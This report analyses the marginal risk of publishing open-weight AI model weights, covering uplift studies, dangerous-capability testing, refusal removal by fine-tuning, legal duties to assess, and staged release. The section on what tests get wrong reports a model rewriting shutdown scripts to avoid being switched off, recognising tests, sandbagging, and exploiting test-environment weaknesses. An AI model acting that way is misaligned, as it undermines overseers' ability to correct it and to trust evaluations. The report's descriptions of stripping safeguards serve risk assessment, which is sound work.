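A newspaper could report that Heron makes hackers eight times as successful while its developer says that Heron adds almost nothing, and both calculations would be correct. Testers could get a third answer by switching off the closed model's safeguards. If the volunteers then succeeded 70 times, Heron would look much less dangerous than a product already on the market, but only because the volunteers had used a version of that product that the public cannot get.

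Comparing Heron with web search measures what AI assistance adds as a whole. This is useful for finding out whether AI helps criminals at all, but it counts help they could already get from other models as part of Heron's effect.

Comparing an open model with a closed one is useful for a developer choosing between publishing weights and offering hosted access. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, and evidence of misuse supports them. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of the accounts it banned. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), underground markets now sell access to models whose safeguards have been defeated. The baseline risk from closed models is therefore well above zero. Hosted models are still less convenient for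 criminals, because the provider may close their account in the middle of an attack, which cannot happen with a privately run copy of Heron.

The right baseline for a release decision today usually includes the strongest existing open-weight model, because that model will remain in circulation whatever the developer does. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports how OpenAI assessed its gpt-oss model before publishing the weights. The researchers gave extra weight to differential harm, the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. They compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three open-weight ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They gave gpt-oss harmful extra training but did not do the same to those three. A criminal could train any of them, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative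 to its rivals than it was.

This baseline also tends to produce the smallest number, so a developer who wants to publish has a reason to prefer it. Two models with similar test scores can still pose different risks. If the older model needs a rack of expensive chips and Heron runs on a gaming computer, Heron may give many more people the same ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models from a year or less earlier. A score per 100 attempts would miss this kind of added risk because it does not count how many people can make an attempt.

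The formula requires comparing the release with everything a given attacker could use without it, including combinations of tools. An intelligence service with its own model and staff gains little from Heron, while a teenager who relies on web search may gain a lot. To estimate the risk honestly, evaluators would calculate the difference separately for each group of likely attackers and add the results.

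### When an equivalent model is six months away

The baseline also changes over time. In another invented example, company A publishes a model on 1 January, and criminals use it to do $10 million of damage a month. If A had kept the weights private, company B would have published an equivalent model on 1 July, and criminals would have used that instead to do the same monthly damage.

Over the year, the damage comes to $120 million with A's release and $60 million without it. The marginal risk of A's release is therefore $60 million, the damage done in the six months before B's model would have arrived. Someone who compared the two situations only in December, when criminals would have had such a model either way, would wrongly put the marginal risk at zero. If B were just a week away, the marginal risk would be a little over $2 million. The claim that a release adds nothing because similar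 models are coming may therefore be almost right or badly wrong, depending on how soon they arrive.

Marginal risk also depends on how certain it is that other models will be released. If B had only an even chance of publishing in July, the expected damage without A's release would fall to $30 million and the marginal risk would rise to $90 million. If B could build its model only by learning from A's weights, the marginal risk would be the whole $120 million, because B's model would not exist without A's release.

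A delay can prevent some damage as well as postpone it, because software companies with access to a strong closed model can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for this reason. The time helps only if people use it, so a hospital that never installs its updates would be no safer.

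### Small steps that add up

Even accurate estimates can mislead when people look at each release separately. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly risk of some AI-assisted disaster is 1%, and that ten companies in turn each publish a model that adds 0.2 percentage points. After the tenth release the risk is 1% + 10 × 0.2%, or 3% a year. If it stayed at that level for ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 26%, compared with about 10% at the original level.

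Each company added just 0.2 percentage points to the risk. The first company's release raised the existing risk by a fifth, while the tenth's raised it by only 7%, from 2.8% to 3%. The same addition looks smaller each time because every release becomes part of the next one's baseline. A rule that approved any model adding less than half a percentage point would have approved all ten.

One remedy is to compare each new model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest competitor. A government could also set a ceiling for the total risk and look more closely at releases as the total approached it. Neither measure makes the tenth company responsible for the whole increase, since it added only 0.2 points, but officials would notice that the yearly risk had tripled.

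The risks do not always add up like this. If ten models offer criminals the same help on the same terms, the later ones may add almost nothing. Risk accumulates when successive models are more capable, cheaper or easier to use than the ones before, and recent open-weight models have become much better at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models on cyberattacks has stayed roughly the same since July. Open models have become more capable over the same period, so a government can infer little from a constant gap about whether total risk is rising.

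### How far open models trail closed ones

To measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, researchers take a leading open-weight model's score on a set of tests, find the earlier closed model that scored about as well, and count the time between the two releases. The result depends on the tests. For general ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. On 3 December, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

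The gap on hacking appears somewhat longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reached that figure in October for GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave every model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that tested particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a website. On these tasks GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February.

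AISI also used practice networks to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack without help. One network imitates a company with about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results from short tasks because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also lacked the active defenders and alarms that a real company might have.

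By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new and better protected networks. Moonshot had published its weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. Neither model completed the hardest network.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The UK and US governments' testing institutes jointly examined the earlier Kimi K3 in July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, they gave each model a known vulnerability and asked it to write a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for top American models. Even one month can matter a lot when the best models improve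 in jumps. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began tracking cyber abilities in 2023.

None of these figures measures marginal risk. The gap between open and closed models shows roughly when an ability that already exists on monitored servers may become available without monitoring. The example of companies A and B instead concerns the time until another developer publishes equivalent weights, which may be short. Between June and November 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot alone released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. These release dates suggest that another open-weight model may match the leading one within only a month or two, but they don't show when the models became equally useful to criminals.

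### Evidence of added harm

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). According to the NCSC, attackers take software that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences, such as Artex, and connect it to an AI model. The software then searches continuously for weaknesses and learns from its failures. The NCSC says attackers can do this cheaply because they can use capable open models or buy access to closed ones from illegal resellers.

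This is the best public evidence that criminals use open-weight models on a significant scale, but it does not establish how much harm the models add. The NCSC mentioned open models and illegal resellers together, without estimating how many attacks relied on each. If open models disappeared, some attackers would turn to the resellers, others would go back to working by hand, and some would presumably give up. The marginal risk includes only the attacks by those who would give up, plus any extra speed or success that open models give the others.

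The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The added risk could still be large, because many organisations do not follow good practice and expected harm depends on the number of attacks as well as their sophistication. A tool that makes an old attack ten times cheaper can lead to many more victims without giving anyone a new skill.

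The timing of the evidence also calls for some caution. Only three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible, because attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Estimating marginal risk requires separating those attacks from additional ones, and the published reports do not provide the figures to do so.

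*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examines the period between the publication of a security fix in a program's source code and the delivery of the update to users. An attacker who reads the fix can work out what was wrong and attack anyone who has not yet received the update. In a controlled test, the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack required only one click from the victim.

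Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, points out that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack. The criminal still has to build a malicious website and get people to visit it. The larger question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) is what would have happened if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which many people treated as a new class of cyberweapon in April, had become available to everyone. Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine", with faster growth in attacks but no sudden leap in danger. After a series of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted being nervous about it.

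Lambert may well be right that there would have been no leap. But faster growth is an added harm, as the example of companies A and B shows, and an attack that happens six months early may harm different people than a later one would have. The evidence so far counts against predictions of immediate collapse but does not support a marginal risk of zero.

For biological weapons, the best evidence comes from a laboratory study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study compares AI directly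 with the web-search baseline, using tasks that required people to handle real equipment rather than answer questions about it.

The result makes it less likely that mid-2025 models could enable an ordinary person to make a bioweapon, but it does not rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Only about five people in each group completed the series, so even a doubling of the success rate would have been hard to detect. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, or about the considerably stronger models available at the end of 2026.

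Marginal risk can also change after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose safety protections can be weakened by further training. New software can have a similar effect without changing the weights. In late 2026, attackers benefited from combining open models with tools such as Artex, and a developer who had tested the model alone would have underestimated what it could help them do. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore account for improvements that other people are likely to make while the model remains in circulation.

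### What the benefits do to the sum

The formula should include some benefits of open weights, because preventing an attack reduces the expected harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the hosting site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach linked to OpenAI. Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that look for vulnerabilities in code. Defenders can run models like these on their own machines without sending details of an unfixed flaw to another company.

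Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. David Chismon of the NCSC also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Their doubts are persuasive for organisations that are slow to update their systems, but less so for large software companies, which can use a model to search their own code before anyone else does. The balance between attack and defence probably varies by type of target, and no study has yet worked it out for a whole economy.

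A net measure also has to weigh the marginal risk against benefits unrelated to preventing attacks. Researchers need the weights to examine a model's internal workings, and AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research. Researchers also need models that stay the same, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a hosted model after the company withdraws it, whereas a downloaded copy remains available. Some social scientists want models without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including how they insult one another.

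People in poorer countries may gain the most from using a model that they could not have afforded to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing time to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Running open-weight models can also be cheap. In AISI's tests, tasks that cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The low price helps criminal gangs as well as small clinics. Kapoor and colleagues caution that economists have hardly measured the wider economic benefits of open models, so a government could easily give them too much or too little weight.

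There is no agreed way to weigh scientific discoveries or cheaper software against a higher risk of an epidemic, but the benefits and the harm need the same baseline. A developer cannot fairly compare the danger with the strongest existing open model and the benefits with a world that has no open models. If Heron adds only two successful break-ins per 100 attempts because a very similar open-weight model already exists, researchers, clinics and defenders can already use that model too, and Heron's added benefit may also be small. If Heron works in a language that the older model handles badly, that is a real added benefit, but it may also help criminals who speak that language.

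## Testing for dangerous capabilities before weights are published

Estimating how much risk a release would add requires first measuring what the model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause grave harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main methods. In an automated assessment, software gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and marks the results. In red-teaming, experts manually try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not, as Hong and colleagues did with novices in a biology laboratory.

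Most of these tests use a harmless substitute for the real task. A tester might ask the model to find the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure, or to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text, an exercise known as capture the flag. A high score means the model has a skill an attacker would need. The attacker would still need materials, money and patience, so the score does not measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

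### Why the published version is the wrong one to test

A provider of hosted access can reasonably test the version that its customers will use, including its filters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that developers of open-weight models similarly often estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. But anyone who downloads the weights can change how the model responds, so the refusal rate doesn't measure the harm that a determined attacker could do with a modified version.

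Testing only the published version of a model can be misleading, as OpenAI's gpt-oss shows. One test consisted of long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score roughly 20% on it, while the published model scored about zero because it always refused to answer. After OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, the copy scored higher than the experts. Some of that gain was new skill, but the refusals had also hidden abilities the model already had.

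An attacker may not have to do this work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they train it for a harmless purpose.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference the safeguards make. They gave models from two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to weapons. Separately, they recorded how often each model complied with openly dangerous requests. They multiplied the two results to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities", since a model is little use to a criminal unless it can answer correctly and also complies with the request. The safety gap is the difference between the score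 with safeguards removed and the score with them intact.

On the biology questions, the smallest Llama model was right about 55% of the time and the largest about 85%. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Applying those two rates to both models gives a rough idea of the effect:

| Llama model | Correct answers | Score at 5% compliance | Score at 95% compliance | Safety gap |
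|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With safeguards on, the larger and smaller models look almost equally harmless. The larger one contains much more knowledge, but the difference becomes visible only when it stops refusing requests. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both model families, so a government that examined only the published versions would miss the added danger of larger models.

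The exact figures deserve less weight than the pattern. The knowledge questions were harmless, and guessing among four answers would give a score of 25%. The method would also exaggerate the danger if a model is worse at answering a dangerous question than at recognising the right option in a list. Some modified models also gave noticeably worse answers to ordinary questions, although one removal technique largely avoided this.

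### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The gpt-oss study of August 2025 did more than remove the model's refusals. OpenAI's researchers tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The last assumption is sensible because a group that could build its own model would gain little from the release. Acting as this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective training techniques to maximize one copy's ability in biology and another's in hacking.

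The biology tests compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, which stood in for what criminals might get by evading o3's safeguards. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped to run further tests. On these, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

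The additional training hardly helped with hacking. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Many failures had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching published code in private could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

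OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them, and this finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The study is good evidence of what skilled people could do with the model in mid-2025. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and its researchers acknowledged that they might have underestimated the worst case because their training data was limited and their software tools were simple. A real attacker might have better tools, as criminals did in late 2026 when they connected open models to Artex.

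### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without filters

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, an outside organisation, to test its V4 Pro model. The resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the results, and it could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model with and without the additional guardrails that a provider can put around a hosted model, and compared it with its predecessor and three rivals.

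Concordia found V4 Pro less capable than the leading open and closed models in all five areas. The model could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia thought it might help people without the relevant knowledge with certain tasks, such as working out why a laboratory experiment had failed.

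The model's safeguards were less reassuring. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when testers adapted their attacks to get around them. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Someone who downloads the weights does not get that protection, so results with guardrails are of little use for judging an open release.

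Even the unfiltered results do not describe the worst case, because Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not retrain it. Its tests showed what a clever user could get out of the original model, but not what an attacker could turn it into, which OpenAI did test for gpt-oss. A model that is weaker than its rivals when published might still overtake them after specialised training, and Concordia's method could not detect this.

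The assessment also came late. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) dates the model's release on Hugging Face to 13 August, and Concordia published its report in late November. DeepSeek may have run its own tests before August, but the public had no independent assessment until the weights had been available for three months. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that under a newer policy DeepSeek announced on 3 December, every model it intends to publish openly must first undergo tests without the server's guardrails.

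### The duty to assess before acting

International courts have already considered whether a state may let a project begin and study its effects later. The Pulp Mills dispute arose after Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills in 2005 (Payne, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, 2010). The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 2010 that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity could cause significant cross-border harm. Uruguay also had to send its assessment to Argentina before granting environmental authorisation, but failed to do so (International Law Observer, *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute*). The court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its duty to protect the river (ICJ, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, press release, 2010).

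A dispute over a road in Costa Rica is a closer precedent for releasing a model without testing it. In December 2010 Costa Rica began building a road that follows the San Juan River for 108 kilometres, along part of its border with Nicaragua. Nicaragua sued, and in 2015 the International Court of Justice found unanimously that Costa Rica had broken its duty to carry out an environmental assessment. The court's press release, *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), explains that the assessment had to come before the work, whereas Costa Rica's studies looked at stretches of road it had already built.

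Nicaragua complained about sediment washing from the road into the river, but the road contributed at most 2% of the river's total load, and Nicaragua did not prove significant harm. Costa Rica had still broken the law by failing to assess the risk. Writers may disagree about whether a careless state breaches the wider no-harm rule when no significant harm follows, but under this ruling it can still breach the duty to assess. Nicaragua's only remedy for that breach was the Court's declaration that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully.

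By analogy, a government that let a developer publish a potentially dangerous model without testing would be at fault from the day of release, even if nobody ever misused the model. An injured state could show this failure without tracing an attack to a particular download, but it would need to establish that link to get compensation.

The analogy with environmental impact assessment has a weakness, because the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has never required an impact assessment for software, and Oyarzábal warned against moving such features of environmental law into other fields. The ICJ's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) helps answer this objection. It extended the duty to assess from industrial activities to any proposed activity that may have a significant adverse impact across a border, and it derived that duty from due diligence. A state cannot take reasonable care over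 a risk it has chosen not to investigate, whether the risk comes from a road or a computer file. If the no-harm rule covers open weights at all, it probably implies some duty to investigate, whatever a court calls the investigation.

Not every model would need a full study. The International Court of Justice (2015) distinguished between finding out whether a project carries a risk and assessing a risk that is present. It considered Costa Rica's road risky partly because of its size, its closeness to the river and the erosion that cutting down trees could cause. It held that Nicaragua did not have to assess its own dredging of the river, because the dredging was too limited to threaten significant harm. Judge Dugard, whom Costa Rica had chosen for the case, dissented on this point and wrote that the Court had not applied the same reasoning to both projects.

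A government could take a similar first step for AI by checking a new model's general ability, and whether its developer had trained it heavily on biology or hacking, before deciding whether to require the kind of test that OpenAI ran. Most small models would need no further testing, though the dissent suggests that lawyers would argue about borderline cases.

The Pulp Mills judgment let each state decide what an assessment must contain, so a government has considerable freedom to choose its tests. But if it tested only the hosted version with all its filters on, it would have assessed a different activity from the one it was about to allow. Costa Rica also argued that an emergency excused it from the assessment. The Court found that Costa Rica had not shown an emergency, and did not decide whether a real one would have been an excuse. A government that skipped testing because a foreign competitor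 was about to publish would have an even harder case to make.

### What the tests can get wrong

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave better than they otherwise would. When Concordia tested V4 Pro without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Concordia warned that the model had often recognised this kind of test, so neither figure is a reliable guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes sandbagging among the forms of deception it examines.

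This is a more serious problem for predicting what a model will choose to do than for measuring how much it could help a criminal. Worst-case testing reduces the problem because the training rewards correct answers and so discourages holding back, but it does not rule the problem out. Testers can also read the model's records for signs of suspicion, as Concordia's testers did.

Those records may also reveal when a test overstates a model's skill. V4 Pro sometimes looked for answers online or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. To keep models from looking up answers, OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking challenges.

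Someone must also decide which test results show that a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" towards creating a known threat, meaning help that they could not have got otherwise. No test score exactly measures this. Outscoring experts on written questions is limited evidence of such uplift, because experts scored about 20% on one of OpenAI's biology tests and 80% on another, and neither test required anyone to handle a virus.

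Zhang finds that testers often do not say what kind of attacker they have in mind. A model that adds nothing for a trained virologist might help a chemistry student a great deal. Zhang proposes that testers describe the attacker before they begin, including the person's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and available time. Medical researchers similarly commit to a method of analysis before they see a trial's results. Choosing the threshold would still require judgement, but the developer could not quietly move it after a bad result. Courts are used to making such judgements, as when they decide whether harm is "significant".

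David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, raises a more basic objection. He told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. Zhang adds that in the same month, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

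Krueger is right that a reassuring test result proves less than an alarming one. If a skilled team makes a model dangerous, it has shown that this can be done, but if it fails, another team might succeed. The tests are still worth running, since the no-harm rule does not require proof of safety, but a government should ask how hard the testers tried before it relies on a reassuring report.

The results also go out of date. In August 2025 no model in OpenAI's study could get through a simulated network unaided. AISI has since measured so much progress in open models that those results are a poor guide to what such models can do now. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. At that rate it more than triples in a year.

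Testers can allow for some later improvements to a published model. OpenAI's researchers, for example, checked whether more computing time or repeated attempts would raise gpt-oss's scores, and mostly found small gains. A cautious government would also want a margin between the test result and the danger threshold.

### States that cannot run the tests

Few governments could repeat the gpt-oss study. It required a leading laboratory's training methods, a great deal of computing power and biologists to write questions whose answers were not online. It also produced a more dangerous copy of the model that had to be kept secure. OpenAI did not publish that copy and described its methods only in general terms.

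Instead of running the tests itself, a state can require the developer to pay for them, preferably on terms like Concordia's.

It can also rely on institutes abroad. CAISI, the US government's testing institute, evaluated DeepSeek V4 using a set of tests it had committed to in advance. DeepSeek had presented the model in its own report as competitive with leading American ones, but CAISI found that the model performed worse on some tests DeepSeek had left out, including one on hacking. These omissions made the model look more capable, but a developer could just as easily leave out results that made its model look dangerous.

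Chinese institutions do similar work. Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 13 models from Chinese and American developers, seven of them open-weight. A small country where a start-up has adapted one of these models could begin with the published results for the original and pay only to test what the adaptation changed.

Relying on foreign institutes is harder before release. Once the weights are public, any institute can download them, but until then it needs the developer's cooperation. A Chinese company may not want to give its unpublished model to an American government institute, or an American company to a Chinese one. The developer could let the institute run its tests on the developer's own computers, or the two governments could agree on a third country's institute. An institute may also keep the details of a biological test secret, so the government relying on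 it sees little more than the conclusion. That government would still have to decide for itself how to act on the release.

### Whether a reasonable state would require testing

Testing does well on most of the five questions for a proposed safeguard. The danger was known, since researchers had shown by 2023 that further training could remove a model's refusals. OpenAI published a method of testing for the consequences in August 2025. The tests are available to any state with a leading developer. For simpler checks, Dombrowski and colleagues have released free software that can remove and measure the safeguards of models with up to about 300 billion parameters on a single server with eight AI chips.

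The cost is also reasonable for the most capable models. A test on the scale of OpenAI's imagined attack might use a few million dollars of computing time, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. If the model passes, the public still gets the weights, only later. Smaller projects would not have to pay for such a test if the government reserved the full study for models that approach or exceed the strongest open ones.

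Testing is effective only if officials can act on a bad result by delaying the release or attaching conditions to it. Accepted standards give the weakest support for requiring tests. OpenAI and DeepSeek have each adopted some form of testing models without their usual safeguards, but no binding international rule requires it, and developers differ in how much they publish. These gaps are not a good reason to omit an affordable test when the possible harm is an epidemic. On balance, a reasonable state would require worst-case testing before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, and a simpler check for other models that might be dangerous.

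The availability argument depends on such tests too. A government that excuses a release because similar models are already available abroad needs measurements of both the new model and the existing ones. OpenAI could call the marginal risk of gpt-oss small because it had tested a modified copy against existing models. A developer that has measured only how often its own model refuses cannot say whether a rival model is equally dangerous once somebody has removed the refusals from both. The comparison also has to come before publication, unlike Costa Rica's studies of its road, which came after the road was built.

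## Staged release and restricted access

Testing a model before release helps only if someone can still act on the results, which is difficult once the developer has promised to publish the weights on a fixed date. In a staged release, the developer first gives a few people access, then expands access as it learns what the model can do and how people use it. It publishes the weights last, or not at all.

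### Four steps from closed to public

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | A few chosen people, on the developer's servers | Choose every user, watch every session, retrain the model before anyone else sees it |
| Hosted access | Anyone with an account | Filter requests, close accounts, withdraw or replace the model |
| Gated download | Approved applicants, on their own machines | Turn applicants away, keep a list of who has a copy |
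| Full publication | Anyone | Offer a newer version and issue warnings |

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025) that a developer can barely monitor a copy on somebody else's computer, if at all. The developer therefore loses most of its control when approved applicants download the weights, before full publication. An applicant can privately remove the model's refusals or pass the file to a friend, and the developer has only a record of who promised not to. After full publication, the developer no longer has a list of who downloads the model, and it can no longer decide against wider release.

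Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the largest one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let university researchers study the model, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse before the final release. By then, two computer science graduates had trained and published their own model of the same size.

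OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. It could not recall weights once it had released them, so at each stage it could withhold only the larger versions. Developers today more often withhold all the weights of their strongest model, run it on their own servers, and gradually give more people access.

### The GLM-5.3 release

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from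 additional training.

Axios reports that Z.ai had let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai wanted the model to be better at finding bugs, but it also became much better at building attacks than the company had intended. A properly informed observer would probably have foreseen some of this, because understanding a flaw well enough to find it is a first step towards exploiting it. A government could reasonably expect a developer that trains a model to find bugs to plan a staged release before the training begins.

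Z.ai published these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks solved out of 869, short / long time limit) | 29 / 39 | 36 / 70 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

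GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the closed models at finding flaws but trailed them by a wide margin at exploiting them. The comparison with Kimi K3, until then one of the strongest open-weight models, is more informative about marginal risk. GLM-5.3 solved nearly three times as many attack tasks as Kimi K3 under the short time limit and almost twice as many under the long one. The Italian IT company noze notes in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* that Z.ai adjusted these limits for each model's speed rather than using ordinary clock time, and that Z.ai does not list the closed models among those it ran on this test itself.

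During the two-week delay, selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, according to WIRED's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for partners and verified users. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan, which started at $18 a month, had hosted access to the rest of the model on launch day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026).

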